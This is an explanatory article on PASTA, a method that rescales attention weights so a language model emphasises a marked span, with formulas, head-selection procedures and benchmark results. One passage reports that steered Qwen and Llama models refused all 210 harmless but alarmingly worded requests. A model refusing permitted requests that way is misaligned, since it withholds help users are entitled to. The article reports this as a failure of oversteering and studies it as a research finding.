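# Post-hoc Attention Steering (PASTA): making a language model attend to marked text

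## How PASTA shifts attention towards marked text

Post-hoc Attention Steering (PASTA) makes a language model give more weight to one part of a prompt than to the rest. The user marks that part, and software alters some of the model's internal calculations while it produces an answer. The method is called "post-hoc" because it does not change the model's parameters, the numbers set during training. Qingru Zhang of the Georgia Institute of Technology developed PASTA during an internship at Microsoft Research, with colleagues from both institutions and from the University of California, Berkeley. They posted the method in November 2023 and presented it at ICLR, a machine learning conference, in 2024.

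*Tell Your Model Where to Attend* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the problem with a prompt that opens with a short biography (Mary is a doctor but used to be a nurse) and ends with an instruction to return Mary's occupation in JSON, a text format with labelled fields that other programs can read. The model answers that Mary is a working professional, which is not in JSON and doesn't name a specific occupation. The user can see that the model missed the last sentence, but has few ways to direct the model to it.

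Writers use bold to emphasize a sentence for human readers. In plain text, they can wrap it in asterisks or quotation marks instead, but in the PASTA paper's tests this often made the model's output worse. The paper suggests that such markers rarely appear in the text from which models learn. Results vary among newer models. *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection* (2026) found that asterisks helped one Llama model follow instructions but lowered the scores of three Qwen models by about two points. PASTA leaves the wording unchanged and acts on attention, the mechanism by which a model combines information from different parts of its input.

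### Attention weights

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer contains multiple attention heads that work in parallel. LLaMA-7B, one of the two models in the main experiments, has 32 layers of 32 heads, or 1,024 heads in total. Each head determines how much every token draws on each earlier token.

It does so with three lists of numbers per token: a query, a key and a value. The match between the query at position *i* and the key at position *j* gives an attention logit, a raw number that can be positive or negative. The softmax function turns a row of logits into attention weights, which lie between 0 and 1 and sum to one. The head's output at position *i* is the average of the values under those weights:

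$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_m e^{s_{im}}}, \qquad h_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, v_j$$

Here *d* is the length of the query. Each row of the table *A* corresponds to a reading position, and each column to a token. A position can draw only on itself and earlier tokens. Software enforces this by adding a second table, the causal mask, to the logits. The mask holds negative infinity for every later token, and the softmax turns those entries into weights of zero, as Modular's *attention mask* page explains.

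### The reweighting rule

PASTA steps in after the softmax and before the averaging, and only in a chosen subset of heads. In those heads it multiplies the weight on every unmarked token by a scaling coefficient, alpha, which was 0.01 in the original experiments. It then divides each row by its new sum, so that the weights again add up to one. With *G* for the set of marked tokens, the new weights are

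$$A'_{ij} = \begin{cases} A_{ij}/C_i & \text{if } j \in G \\ \alpha A_{ij}/C_i & \text{if } j \notin G \end{cases} \qquad \text{where } C_i = \sum_{j \in G} A_{ij} + \alpha \sum_{j \notin G} A_{ij}$$

Write *p* for the share of attention that the marked tokens held between them before steering. The unmarked tokens held 1 − *p*, so the new sum is *p* + alpha(1 − *p*), and the marked share becomes

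$$p' = \frac{p}{p + \alpha(1 - p)}$$

Suppose a steered head gives 0.10 of its attention to the instruction and 0.90 to Mary's biography when the model is about to write the first word of its answer. PASTA multiplies the biography's 0.90 by 0.01, which leaves 0.009. The attention weights now sum to 0.109, so the instruction's share is 0.10 divided by 0.109, or about 0.92. A head that gave the instruction only 0.01 before steering would end up giving it about 0.50.

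| Marked share before steering | After, with alpha = 0.1 | After, with alpha = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.50 |
| 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.92 |
| 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.99 |

PASTA raises the ratio of marked to unmarked attention by a factor of 1/alpha, which is 100 at the original setting. Multiplying the marked weights by 100 would have the same effect after renormalization, but Zhang and colleagues scaled the other tokens down because this is more numerically stable.

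The PASTA paper also considers adding a large constant to the finished weights of the marked tokens, but rejects this because it would flatten the differences among them. PASTA changes the balance between marked and unmarked tokens while keeping the proportions within each group. If the marked share of 0.10 is split between two tokens at 0.06 and 0.04, PASTA raises them to about 0.55 and 0.37, so the first still counts one and a half times as much as the second. Adding 10 to each weight and renormalizing would instead bring both to about 0.48, removing the difference in weight that the head had learned.

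Adding log(alpha) to the logit of every unmarked token before the softmax has exactly the same effect as the rule above. The softmax exponentiates each logit, and *e* raised to the power *s* + log(alpha) equals alpha times *e* raised to *s*. The softmax also does the renormalizing. When alpha is 0.01, log(alpha) is about −4.6. Later papers mostly write PASTA this way. *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* (2025) adds log(alpha) to the unmarked logits. *Model Tells Itself Where to Attend* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) subtracts log(100), which is the same as adding log(0.01). It also introduces AutoPASTA, a version in which the model itself picks the sentence to emphasize.

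The position of the marked span also matters. PASTA changes nothing at a position that cannot attend to any marked token, because every weight in its row shrinks by the same factor and dividing by their sum restores them. In Mary's prompt, the instruction comes last. The biography's tokens cannot attend to it, so the model processes them just as it would without PASTA. Only the instruction's own tokens and the answer attend to the input differently. In another of the paper's tasks, the marked span is the first sentence of a biography, so the reweighting affects every later position.

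This arithmetic describes a single head. Steering a head in an early layer changes the inputs to later layers, including their queries and keys, so we can't predict the effect on the answer from a marked share of 0.92 in one head and need experiments to measure it.

### How small to make alpha

At alpha = 1 the rule does nothing. At alpha = 0 the steered heads drop unmarked text entirely, and Zhang and colleagues warn against this setting because it removes context that the model needs. For example, Mary's occupation is in the unmarked biography, not the marked instruction. Setting alpha to 0 would also make the rule divide by zero at any position with no marked token to attend to, because the row sum there would be zero. The formula in the paper allows alpha to be zero, but the conference slides by Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2024) require it to be positive.

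Between those ends, the original PASTA paper found performance on two tasks "fairly robust" to the choice of alpha and fixed it at 0.01. In the AutoPASTA tests, Zhang and colleagues scaled down unmarked tokens by factors from 50 to 3,000, using an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on a question-answering task, and also saw no dramatic change. But those factors correspond to alphas from 0.02 down to about 0.0003, which are all strong enough to leave the marked share little room to vary. A share of 0.10 becomes 0.85 at the weakest setting and more than 0.99 at the strongest.

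*Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection* went outside that range. In its 2026 tests with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a later model already trained to follow instructions, 0.01 often led to oversteering, in which the marked instruction crowds out the rest of the task. A search over settings on IFEval, a benchmark of 541 prompts with instructions that a program can check, selected 0.1. As the table shows, this value steers much more gently, raising an instruction's share of a head's attention from a tenth to about half. The models, tasks and steered heads differ between these studies, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of alpha. Still, 0.1 is worth trying alongside 0.01 when applying PASTA to a recent model.

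A demonstration from IBM shows what oversteering can look like, although IBM presents it as a success. The prompt contains four instructions (write one sentence, do not answer questions about crypto, use the word "blue", do not reveal the instructions) and then asks which cryptocurrency is popular. Without steering, a small Qwen model names Bitcoin. IBM's *PASTA* notebook then marks the instructions, sets alpha to 0.01 and steers every head in the first layer. The new answer is about a quick brown fox in blue jeans. It avoids crypto and contains the word "blue", but it neither answers nor declines the user's question, which was in the unmarked text. One example is weak evidence, and the original method selects heads more carefully than by steering a whole layer.

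### Running PASTA with pastalib

Zhang (2023) released the code as a Python library called pastalib, which works on top of Transformers, Hugging Face's library for loading and running language models. A user first loads a model and its tokenizer, the component that cuts text into tokens, and then lists the heads to steer by layer and head number. The example in the documentation steers 15 heads of LLaMA-7B, spread over eight layers. The user passes this list to a `PASTA` object, together with alpha = 0.01 and the setting `scale_position="exclude"`, which makes the library scale down attention to everything outside the marked span.

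The user passes the marked span as a plain string that exactly copies the words to emphasize. The library finds the matching tokens using a record of the characters each token covers. The call to `apply_steering` attaches a hook to each listed layer, a small function that edits the inputs to the attention calculation just before it runs. Inside the `apply_steering` block, the user calls the model's ordinary `generate` function. In the documentation's version of the Mary example, the plain model replies only that the answer should be in JSON format, while the steered model returns a record with the name Mary and the occupation Doctor.

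The hook uses the logit form of the rule. The software already adds a mask to the logits to hide later tokens, so PASTA only has to add log(alpha) to the mask's entries for unmarked tokens in the chosen heads.

As the model writes, each new token joins the input. PASTA's formula does not specify whether these tokens join the unmarked set and are scaled down with it, which matters for long answers. IBM has ported the method to its own toolkit, AISteer360, with the same parameter names. In the source code on the reference page, IBM's *PASTA*, the scaling in "exclude" mode stops at the end of the prompt, so generated tokens keep their full weight.

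The generated tokens therefore gain attention along with the marked span. Suppose that halfway through an answer, a steered head gives 0.10 of its attention to the instruction, 0.30 to the answer so far and 0.60 to the biography. IBM's code scales down only the biography's share, from 0.60 to 0.006. The weights now sum to 0.406, so after renormalization the instruction gets about 0.25 and the answer so far about 0.74. If the code had also scaled down the generated text, the instruction would have received 0.92. The emphasis on the instruction is therefore strongest at the first word and can weaken as the answer grows, while the biography gets little attention throughout.

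The port has other pitfalls. Its default mode is "include", under which an alpha below 1 suppresses the marked span, so copying 0.01 from the paper without changing the mode reverses the intended effect. If the marked string does not match the prompt exactly, the code prints a message and continues without steering. If there are two separate marked spans, the code processes them one after the other, each time scaling down all the prompt text outside the current span. Each marked span is therefore scaled down once and the unmarked prompt text twice, which keeps the intended ratio between them. Generated tokens are not scaled down at all, so their weight rises a hundredfold relative to the marked spans.

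PASTA overwrites attention weights while the model is running, so being able to read them is not enough. Zhang and colleagues point out that it does not need the model's parameters or the outputs of other components. A service that only takes in and returns text does not let users change attention weights, so in practice the user runs an open-weight model or persuades whoever runs the model to build the method in.

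PASTA may not work even on an open model. The pastalib documentation lists support for only LLaMA, LLaMA-2 and GPT-J, and *Attention-Aligned Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2025), which tried PASTA as a component, went back to Llama for that reason. PASTA's hook also needs an attention mask to edit. In *Missing attention_mask on hook*, riedgar-ms, a user of Microsoft's Phi models, reported that it worked on Phi-3 but received an empty mask on Phi-4. IBM's port builds a mask when none arrives, and IBM's demonstration also switches the model to the "eager" implementation of attention, which computes the full table of weights. According to the 2026 tests, edits at the attention level are incompatible with fused attention kernels such as FlashAttention, fast GPU code that never stores that table, so a model using PASTA runs somewhat slower.

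## How to choose the attention heads

PASTA can steer any attention head, but whether it helps depends on which heads the user steers. When Zhang and colleagues steered all 1,024 heads of LLaMA-7B at once on a task that required JSON output, the model did worse than with the plain prompt. They attributed this to what later papers call oversteering. When they steered one layer or one head at a time, scores varied widely between layers and between heads in the same layer. Steering a set of heads that they picked by testing each one worked much better than any of these options.

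Some later methods steer every head instead of selecting some. *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* argues that a small constant boost hardly changes heads that give the instruction almost no attention, so they don't need to be excluded. PASTA's steering at alpha = 0.01 is much stronger than such a boost.

### Profiling step by step

Zhang and colleagues call their search for suitable heads profiling. It has four steps:

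1. Collect several tasks in which part of each prompt is marked, and draw about 1,000 training examples from each.
2. Steer one head, leave all the others alone, and measure how well the model does on each task's examples. Repeat this for every head in the model.
3. For each task, rank the heads by these scores.
4. Keep the heads that are among the top *k* in every task's ranking.

If *R*⁽ⁱ⁾ is the ranking for task *i* and there are *m* tasks, the steered set is

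$$\mathcal{H} = \bigcap_{i=1}^{m} R^{(i)}_{1:k}$$

The original experiments used four tasks: answering in JSON, replacing "he" and "she" with "they", naming a person's occupation from a biography (BiasBios), and accepting a new fact that replaces an old one (CounterFact). In the multi-task setting, profiling uses all four. In the task-agnostic setting, it leaves out the task being tested and uses the other three.

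Profiling LLaMA-7B on four tasks takes about 4.1 million example runs (1,024 heads × 4 tasks × 1,000 examples). GPT-J, the other model in the main experiments, has 448 heads and needs about 1.8 million. In the JSON and pronoun tasks, each run produces a whole written answer. A user has to profile each model only once, and can then try different values of *k* without profiling it again.

The rankings measure each head's effect when it is steered alone. PASTA steers dozens of heads together, and two that each help alone may together put too much emphasis on the marked text. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared sets of different sizes on separate validation examples, 1,000 per task, before the final test on 5,000 more.

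### How far the tasks agree on the best heads

On LLaMA-7B, *k* = 300, 400 and 500 gave sets of 25, 53 and 86 heads. On GPT-J, *k* = 250, 275, 300 and 350 gave sets of 52, 72, 111 and 153. Some heads would make the lists for all four tasks by luck, so these numbers don't by themselves show that some heads are useful for every task.

If the four rankings were unrelated, a given head would be in the top *k* for one task with probability *k*/*N*, where *N* is the number of heads in the model, and in the top *k* for all four with probability (*k*/*N*)⁴. The expected number of such heads would therefore be *N*(*k*/*N*)⁴.

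| Model | *k* | *k* as a share of all heads | Heads in the set | Expected from unrelated rankings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 300 | 29% | 25 | 7.5 |
| LLaMA-7B | 400 | 39% | 53 | 24 |
| LLaMA-7B | 500 | 49% | 86 | 58 |
| GPT-J | 250 | 56% | 52 | 43 |
| GPT-J | 275 | 61% | 72 | 64 |
| GPT-J | 300 | 67% | 111 | 90 |
| GPT-J | 350 | 78% | 153 | 167 |

Zhang and colleagues give the set sizes directly after stating that they profiled on four tasks, which supports using an exponent of four. With only three lists, the expected numbers for LLaMA-7B would rise to about 26, 61 and 119.

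Unrelated rankings would produce sets that typically vary by about three to six heads around the expected size. The LLaMA-7B sets are at least 17 heads larger than expected, so the tasks agree to some extent on which heads are useful. The agreement is clearest at *k* = 300, where the set is more than three times the expected size. But three of the four tasks use the same collection of biographies, and two of those mark an instruction at the end of the prompt. Some of the shared heads may suit that kind of prompt rather than marked text in general.

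The evidence for GPT-J is weaker. The sizes of its two smallest sets could be due to chance, the third set is somewhat larger than expected, and the largest is smaller than expected. The values of *k* are also high for a model with 448 heads. The top 350 excludes only the worst 22% of heads, so at that setting the intersection mainly removes heads that do badly on at least one task.

### Intersection, union or task-specific heads

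Zhang and colleagues compared the intersection with two alternatives. The union contains every head that ranks near the top for at least one task, with a lower cutoff than the intersection. A task-specific set contains only the best heads for the task at hand.

| Heads steered | LLaMA-7B, average of four tasks | GPT-J, average of four tasks | GPT-J, valid JSON | GPT-J, correct occupation in JSON |
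|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intersection | 95.46 | 85.22 | 91.50 | 18.63 |
| Union | 92.22 | 88.21 | 72.61 | 64.89 |
| Task-specific | 96.57 | 93.29 | 85.71 | 79.39 |

Task-specific heads have the best average on both models. On LLaMA-7B, their lead over the intersection is only about one point, which may not justify keeping a separate set for each task. On GPT-J, the lead is eight points, almost all of it from the JSON task. Without that task, the averages would be 95.3 for the intersection, 94.7 for the union and 96.9 for task-specific heads.

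With the intersection, GPT-J usually wrote valid JSON but included the correct occupation less than a fifth of the time, compared with 25.09% for the plain prompt. For this task, Zhang and colleagues steered 153 heads, about a third of the model's total and the largest of the four GPT-J sets.

As the researchers steered more heads in LLaMA-7B, the model followed the marked instruction more often. Past a certain point, however, it gave fewer correct occupations in the JSON task and wrote less fluently in the pronoun task. They recommend steering a moderate number of heads, typically 50 to 150. For LLaMA-7B, 50 to 100 worked best.

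The range does not always apply. In the AutoPASTA experiments, Zhang and colleagues steered only 24 heads of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, four in each of six layers. For the 70-billion-parameter version, they steered 20 heads on one dataset and 64 on another. They too found that steering more heads could slightly lower performance.

### Whether heads transfer to a tuned model

If the same heads worked in a base model and its fine-tuned versions, one round of profiling would be enough for all of them. Zhang and colleagues tested this by selecting heads on LLaMA-7B and using them in Vicuna-7B, a version of LLaMA-7B fine-tuned to follow instructions. They concluded that fine-tuned models do not need new profiling.

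Their results support this for three of the four tasks. With LLaMA's multi-task heads, Vicuna's accuracy rose from 95.7% to 98.8% on pronouns and from 90.7% to 96.4% on occupations. On CounterFact, the share of cases in which it preferred the new fact rose from 61.1% to 99.8%. The JSON results are different:

| Heads steered in Vicuna-7B | Valid JSON | Correct occupation in JSON |
|---|---|---|
| None (plain prompt) | 65.41 | 61.78 |
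| LLaMA's multi-task heads | 66.09 | 56.00 |
| LLaMA's task-specific heads | 90.54 | 86.53 |
| Heads from new profiling with 200 examples | 98.56 | 94.56 |

On a tuned model, LLaMA's multi-task heads barely changed format accuracy and made the answers worse. LLaMA's task-specific heads transferred well, but new profiling added another eight points on both measures. Borrowed heads are therefore a reasonable first attempt on a tuned model, but they need testing on the intended task, and new profiling may still be worthwhile.

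Heads can also transfer between similar tasks. For AutoPASTA, Zhang and colleagues selected heads on one of two question-answering datasets, Natural Questions and HotpotQA, and used them on the other. The transferred heads beat the plain prompt for all three models on both datasets. In two of the six cases, they also beat heads selected on the target dataset by more than seven points, so profiling on the target dataset does not always find the best heads.

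### Cheaper ways to search

The simplest way to reduce the work of profiling is to use fewer examples. In the JSON task, Zhang and colleagues cut the profiling sample for LLaMA-7B from 1,000 examples to 200. Format accuracy fell only from 95.56% to 95.04%, and answer accuracy from 86.83% to 84.17%. The scores for 1,000 examples match those of the task-specific heads, so the test gives little evidence of how well an intersection of four rankings would perform with the smaller sample.

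Profiling on fewer examples takes fewer runs, but it also makes the heads harder to rank. *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection* calculated that full profiling of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct would take over a million runs for a single task. Its PASTA baseline instead used 10 or 11 examples per benchmark and steered 50 task-specific heads. If each of ten examples is scored as right or wrong, only 11 scores are possible, so many of the model's 1,024 heads must tie and the choice among them is largely arbitrary.

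On school mathematics problems with a required JSON format, this version of PASTA raised format accuracy from 79.2% to 98.9%, even with the gentler alpha of 0.1. But the share of correct solutions fell from 82.7% to 62.7%. Because the experiment didn't isolate the effect of the small profiling sample, it is not a fair test of PASTA with full profiling.

AutoPASTA tests fewer heads by using a coarse-to-fine search. It first steers each layer as a whole, keeps the best few layers, and then tests individual heads only in those. With 32 layers of 32 heads and six layers kept, this takes 32 + 6 × 32 = 224 evaluations instead of 1,024, each on the full profiling sample. In a test on Natural Questions, Zhang and colleagues found that Vicuna-7B answered 15.4% of questions exactly with this search, 14.8% with the full search and 8.1% without steering. The coarse-to-fine search would miss a useful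 head in a layer that does badly as a whole, but this did no visible harm in that test.

Heads can also be chosen without steering them first. *Post-Hoc Attention Steering of Large Language Models for Robust Code Understanding* (2026) measures how much attention each head gives to the relevant parts of the prompt just before the model writes its first token, then keeps the highest-scoring quarter of the heads in each steered layer. This needs only a small calibration set and no separate test of each head. But it assumes that the heads that already attend to the right text are the best ones to steer, whereas profiling measures how steering affects the answer.

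*Spectral Attention Steering for Prompt Highlighting* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) compared the original search with two versions of a quick one on five Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models. The quick search measures how far a head's internal representation of the answer words shifts when an irrelevant question is replaced with a relevant one, and selects the heads with large shifts. In these models, several attention heads share one set of keys and values, which the two versions handle differently. The original search took about two hours, and the quick ones one to two minutes. All three searches chose heads for PASTA's own reweighting rule.

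| Model | CounterFact, original search | CounterFact, better quick search | Pronouns, plain prompt | Pronouns, original search | Pronouns, better quick search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 97.16 | 83.62 | 93.14 | 47.20 | 95.82 |
| Qwen3-8B | 92.70 | 82.08 | 98.00 | 82.27 | 98.86 |
| Qwen3-14B | 76.84 | 69.52 | 98.42 | 90.98 | 85.53 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 74.28 | 78.36 | 41.34 | 16.09 | 67.39 |
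| Gemma 3 12B | 62.68 | 68.30 | 93.92 | 68.47 | 65.67 |

The original search found the best heads for CounterFact on all three Qwen models. On pronouns, its heads made every model score lower than with the plain prompt, and they halved the score on Qwen3-4B. The quick search was also unreliable, as one of its versions scored only 55.40 on pronouns with Qwen3-4B. For naming occupations, a quick search found the best heads on four of the five models.

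The table favors the quick search because it shows whichever version did better in each case. Even so, no routine was best in every case, and the extra two hours did not guarantee a better set of heads. The choice of heads can also matter more than most other settings. On Qwen3-4B, changing only the heads changed the pronoun score by almost 49 points.

### Choosing *k* and checking the set

For LLaMA-7B and GPT-J, users can start from the multi-task, task-agnostic and task-specific sets that Zhang and colleagues released with their code. For any other model, it is safest to profile the exact version they will run. The profiling should include labelled examples of the intended task if they are available. About 200 examples per task and a coarse-to-fine search are a sensible start when computing time is short.

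The right *k* depends on the number of heads in the model, *N*, and the number of tasks, *m*, so copying 400 from the LLaMA-7B experiments is not enough. It is better to calculate the intersection for several values of *k* and pick those that give sets of roughly 25, 50 and 100 heads. If the tasks' rankings were unrelated, the intersection would contain about *N*(*k*/*N*)*ᵐ* heads. If the actual sets are no larger than that, task-specific heads are the better choice.

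The next step is to test each candidate set on examples not used for profiling. The test should score how well the model follows the marked instruction separately from how well it does the rest of the task, because a score for valid JSON alone would not have shown GPT-J's wrong answers. It should also include alphas of 0.01 and 0.1, because more heads may be usable with weaker steering. Testing three sets at two alphas on 1,000 examples takes 6,000 runs, compared with 4.1 million for full profiling.

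It helps to compare the profiled heads with the plain prompt and with a random set of heads of the same size. If the random heads do just as well, the profiling has not found anything useful, and the user should try more examples or a different search before relying on the profiled heads.

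## How much PASTA improves instruction following and the use of new facts

Zhang and colleagues tested PASTA on four tasks, with 5,000 test examples for each. Three of the tasks use biographies from BiasBios, a dataset that other researchers built to study gender bias in predicting people's occupations.

| Task | What the model has to do | Marked span | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| JSON Formatting | Read a biography and return the person's occupation in JSON | The instruction at the end | Share of outputs that are valid JSON; share that also give the right occupation |
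| Pronouns Changing | Rewrite a biography with "they" in place of "she" and "he", and name the occupation | The instruction at the end | Share of "she" and "he" changed; the same for all gendered pronouns |
| BiasBios | Complete a sentence about the person's occupation | The first sentence of the biography | Share of cases in which the right occupation is the most probable of 28 |
| CounterFact | Answer a question after reading an old fact and a new one that contradicts it | The new fact | Share of cases in which the new answer is more probable than the old one; the same for reworded questions |

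In one CounterFact example, the prompt states that Kevin Garnett was previously a professional basketball player but is currently a professional baseball player, then asks for his profession. The model has to set aside both the old fact in the prompt and what it learned about Garnett in training. It is scored as correct if it gives "baseball player" a higher probability than "basketball player", whether or not it would write that answer, so random guessing would score about 50%.

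### Results on the original models

For LLaMA-7B, the scores (in percent) were as follows. The average gives each task equal weight.

| Score | Zero-shot | Few-shot | PASTA, task-agnostic | PASTA, multi-task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid JSON | 60.00 | 84.85 | 88.16 | 96.64 |
| Right occupation in JSON | 54.94 | 73.58 | 49.08 | 85.09 |
| "She" and "he" changed | 71.84 | 59.06 | 83.65 | 96.42 |
| All gendered pronouns changed | 66.28 | 55.27 | 81.31 | 95.84 |
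| BiasBios | 87.36 | 88.79 | 93.54 | 95.28 |
| CounterFact, original questions | 58.50 | 87.45 | 98.82 | 99.60 |
| CounterFact, reworded questions | 52.03 | 49.82 | 99.03 | 99.57 |
| Average of the four tasks | 67.29 | 73.45 | 85.89 | 95.46 |

PASTA with multi-task heads had the best result on every metric. On CounterFact, few-shot prompting, which put three worked examples before the question, raised the score on the original questions to 87.45% but left it near 50% when the researchers reworded them. PASTA scored about 99% on both versions.

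GPT-J averaged 44.96 with zero-shot prompting and 59.65 with few-shot prompting. PASTA raised its average to 77.80 with task-agnostic heads and 85.22 with multi-task heads. Zhang and colleagues tested PASTA on the larger LLaMA-13B only with multi-task heads. It averaged about 96.5, again with equal weight for each task, compared with 59.8 for zero-shot and 67.4 for few-shot prompting.

PASTA also helped with reworded instructions, though the wording still mattered. Without steering, a shorter JSON instruction cut LLaMA-7B's share of valid outputs from 60.0% to 36.0%. With PASTA, the model still produced valid JSON 87.4% of the time under the shorter instruction, but the share of occupations it identified correctly fell from 85.1% to 65.9%.

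### What the 22% figure means

The PASTA paper's abstract reports an average accuracy improvement of 22% for LLaMA-7B. This is the difference in percentage points between few-shot prompting (73.45) and PASTA with multi-task heads (95.46). That PASTA result relies on training examples from the task being tested. Without them, the average was 85.89, a gain of about 12 points. The smaller gain is the better guide for users who have no labelled examples of their task.

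Few-shot prompting was also an uneven baseline. It did worse than the plain prompt on the pronoun task, where its score of 59.06% is the mean for five sets of worked examples, whose scores ranged from 43.86% to 84.87%. The best set slightly outperformed task-agnostic PASTA. The pronoun task and CounterFact together account for about four fifths of the 22-point gain, so choosing the worked examples more carefully could have reduced that gain noticeably.

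### When emphasis crowds out the rest of the prompt

The JSON task shows most clearly that a steered model can follow the marked instruction and still give the wrong answer. An output counts as correct only if it is valid JSON and contains the right occupation, so dividing the share of correct outputs by the share of valid outputs gives the fraction of valid outputs that are correct.

| Model and method | Valid JSON | Right occupation | Right among valid outputs |
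|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B, zero-shot | 60.00 | 54.94 | 92% |
| LLaMA-7B, task-agnostic PASTA | 88.16 | 49.08 | 56% |
| LLaMA-7B, multi-task PASTA | 96.64 | 85.09 | 88% |
| GPT-J, zero-shot | 28.83 | 25.09 | 87% |
| GPT-J, task-agnostic PASTA | 46.68 | 34.71 | 74% |
| GPT-J, multi-task PASTA | 91.50 | 18.63 | 20% |

Task-agnostic steering made LLaMA-7B much better at writing JSON but lowered its share of right answers from 54.94% to 49.08%. When multi-task heads were steered in GPT-J, only one in five of its valid JSON outputs named the right occupation.

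PASTA probably caused this by reducing the model's attention to the biography too much. The marked instruction included a blank template with fields for a name and an occupation, so the model could get the format from the marked text alone. But the occupation appeared only in the biography, and PASTA scaled down attention to the biography by a factor of 100 in 153 of GPT-J's heads.

The results of two changes to the prompt fit this explanation. When Zhang and colleagues shortened the instruction and removed the template, GPT-J with PASTA produced valid outputs less often (54.1% of the time) but named the right occupation more often (37.0%). When they instead kept the template and put the instruction before the biography, the model with PASTA wrote valid JSON 77.5% of the time and named the right occupation 68.1% of the time. However, the second version was also easier without steering, so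 these results don't isolate the effect of drawing attention away from the biography.

On the pronoun task, GPT-J with task-agnostic heads changed 91.62% of the pronouns, but its fluency was only 3.00, compared with 5.91 for the plain prompt. Fluency is the average entropy of the two-word and three-word sequences in an output, and it is low when a text keeps repeating itself. Zhang and colleagues used it to detect broken text and discarded any result below 3.0, so this result was right at the cutoff.

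When asked to rewrite a photographer's biography, the steered LLaMA-7B repeated "They are a photographer" over and over and left out her awards, residencies and exhibitions. This output had a similarly low fluency score of 2.89. GPT-J's outputs were on average almost as repetitive, so its score of 91.62% is poor evidence that it could rewrite a biography.

Over-emphasis also occurs in newer models. In *Spotlight Your Instructions*, Venkateswaran and Contractor (2025) gave models a list of harmful topics and told them to reply "I cannot answer" to requests about those topics and to answer everything else. They used PASTA to emphasize these instructions. The test included 210 harmless requests with alarming wording, such as how to "blow up" on social media. Under PASTA, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B refused all 210. Venkateswaran and Contractor attribute the refusals to the fixed strength of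 the steering and the choice of heads.

### What the scores leave out

In BiasBios and CounterFact, the marked span contains the answer. The first sentence of a biography usually states the occupation, and the new fact states what the model should reply. These tests therefore measure whether a model uses information that someone has already found for it, not whether PASTA helps it find the answer in a long document. This use of marked information is helpful when an application knows which part of its input is newest or most reliable. In CounterFact, a person who can locate the new fact could also simply delete the old one, but the original experiments did not compare PASTA with that alternative.

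The JSON and pronoun tasks are closer to everyday use because users know which words are their instruction. But the original pronoun score gave full marks to an empty output, because it contains no "she" or "he". Li and colleagues report that the public peer review of the PASTA paper had pointed out this flaw.

In the PASTA paper, Zhang and colleagues check the quality of the text with a fluency cut-off and a consistency score. Consistency measures how closely the vocabulary of an output resembles that of reference texts. For LLaMA-7B with multi-task heads, they found that fluency and consistency were comparable to those of the plain prompt. On CounterFact, fluency was 4.89 with PASTA and 4.96 without it, while consistency rose from 11.64 to 19.29.

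The fluency check limits how much empty outputs could have inflated the pronoun score. An empty text has an entropy of zero, which lowers the average fluency score. LLaMA-7B's fluency on pronouns fell from 6.10 without steering to 5.43 with multi-task heads. If the non-empty outputs were as varied as before, about 11% of the outputs could have been empty. By the same calculation, nearly half of GPT-J's outputs with task-agnostic heads could have been empty.

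The consistency check is less convincing. Zhang and colleagues say that outputs scoring above 13 are meaningful and readable, and that repetitive or meaningless text scores below 8. But the repetitive photographer output scored 14.18.

In their 2026 retest, Li and colleagues replaced the original pronoun score with one that also requires the model to keep the rest of the text:

$$\text{P. Score} = w \times \frac{|T_{\text{original}} \cap T_{\text{output}}|}{|T_{\text{original}}|}$$

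Here *w* is the fraction of pronouns that the model changed correctly, and each *T* is the set of other content words in a text. A model that changes nine of ten pronouns and keeps 80% of the words scores 0.72, while an empty output scores zero. The new score is still unaffected by word order and repetition, and it does not measure whether the model named the occupation, which was the second half of the instruction.

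### Retests on newer models

Li and colleagues ran three of the four tests on base versions of Qwen3 and on Gemma 3. They dropped the JSON task because modern models do almost perfectly on it.

Each cell below gives the score for the unsteered prompt, then for the same prompt with double asterisks around the marked span, then for PASTA. The PASTA scores are the best of three head selections.

| Model | CounterFact | BiasBios | Pronouns (corrected score) |
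|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 45.00 / 57.70 / 97.16 | 79.84 / 82.94 / 89.58 | 93.14 / 95.76 / 95.82 |
| Qwen3-8B | 39.04 / 56.24 / 92.70 | 76.08 / 80.60 / 86.32 | 98.00 / 98.10 / 98.86 |
| Qwen3-14B | 37.56 / 45.52 / 76.84 | 85.22 / 90.94 / 88.46 | 98.42 / 98.86 / 90.98 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 55.04 / 57.56 / 78.36 | 89.90 / 91.00 / 82.58 | 41.34 / 38.86 / 67.39 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 45.34 / 48.72 / 68.30 | 91.26 / 92.90 / 94.72 | 93.92 / 95.78 / 68.47 |

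PASTA's strongest result is on CounterFact, where it raised every model's score by at least 22 points and beat marking the text with asterisks by at least 19. But the original models had scored almost 100% with PASTA, and of the newer models, only the two smaller Qwen models came close. Within each model family, the score with PASTA fell as the models got larger.

PASTA's gains on BiasBios are smaller and less reliable. It raised accuracy by three to ten points on four of the five models but lowered it by seven points on Gemma 3 4B. On Qwen3-14B, asterisks worked better than PASTA.

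On the pronoun task, four of the five models already scored above 93 without steering, so they had little room to improve. Only Gemma 3 4B, which scored poorly without steering, improved substantially. PASTA raised the scores of the two smaller Qwen models by at most three points and lowered Qwen3-14B's by seven. Gemma 3 12B's score fell from 93.92 to 68.47. Because the corrected score combines pronoun changes with how much of the biography is kept, it doesn't show whether the steered model changed fewer pronouns or lost more of the biography.

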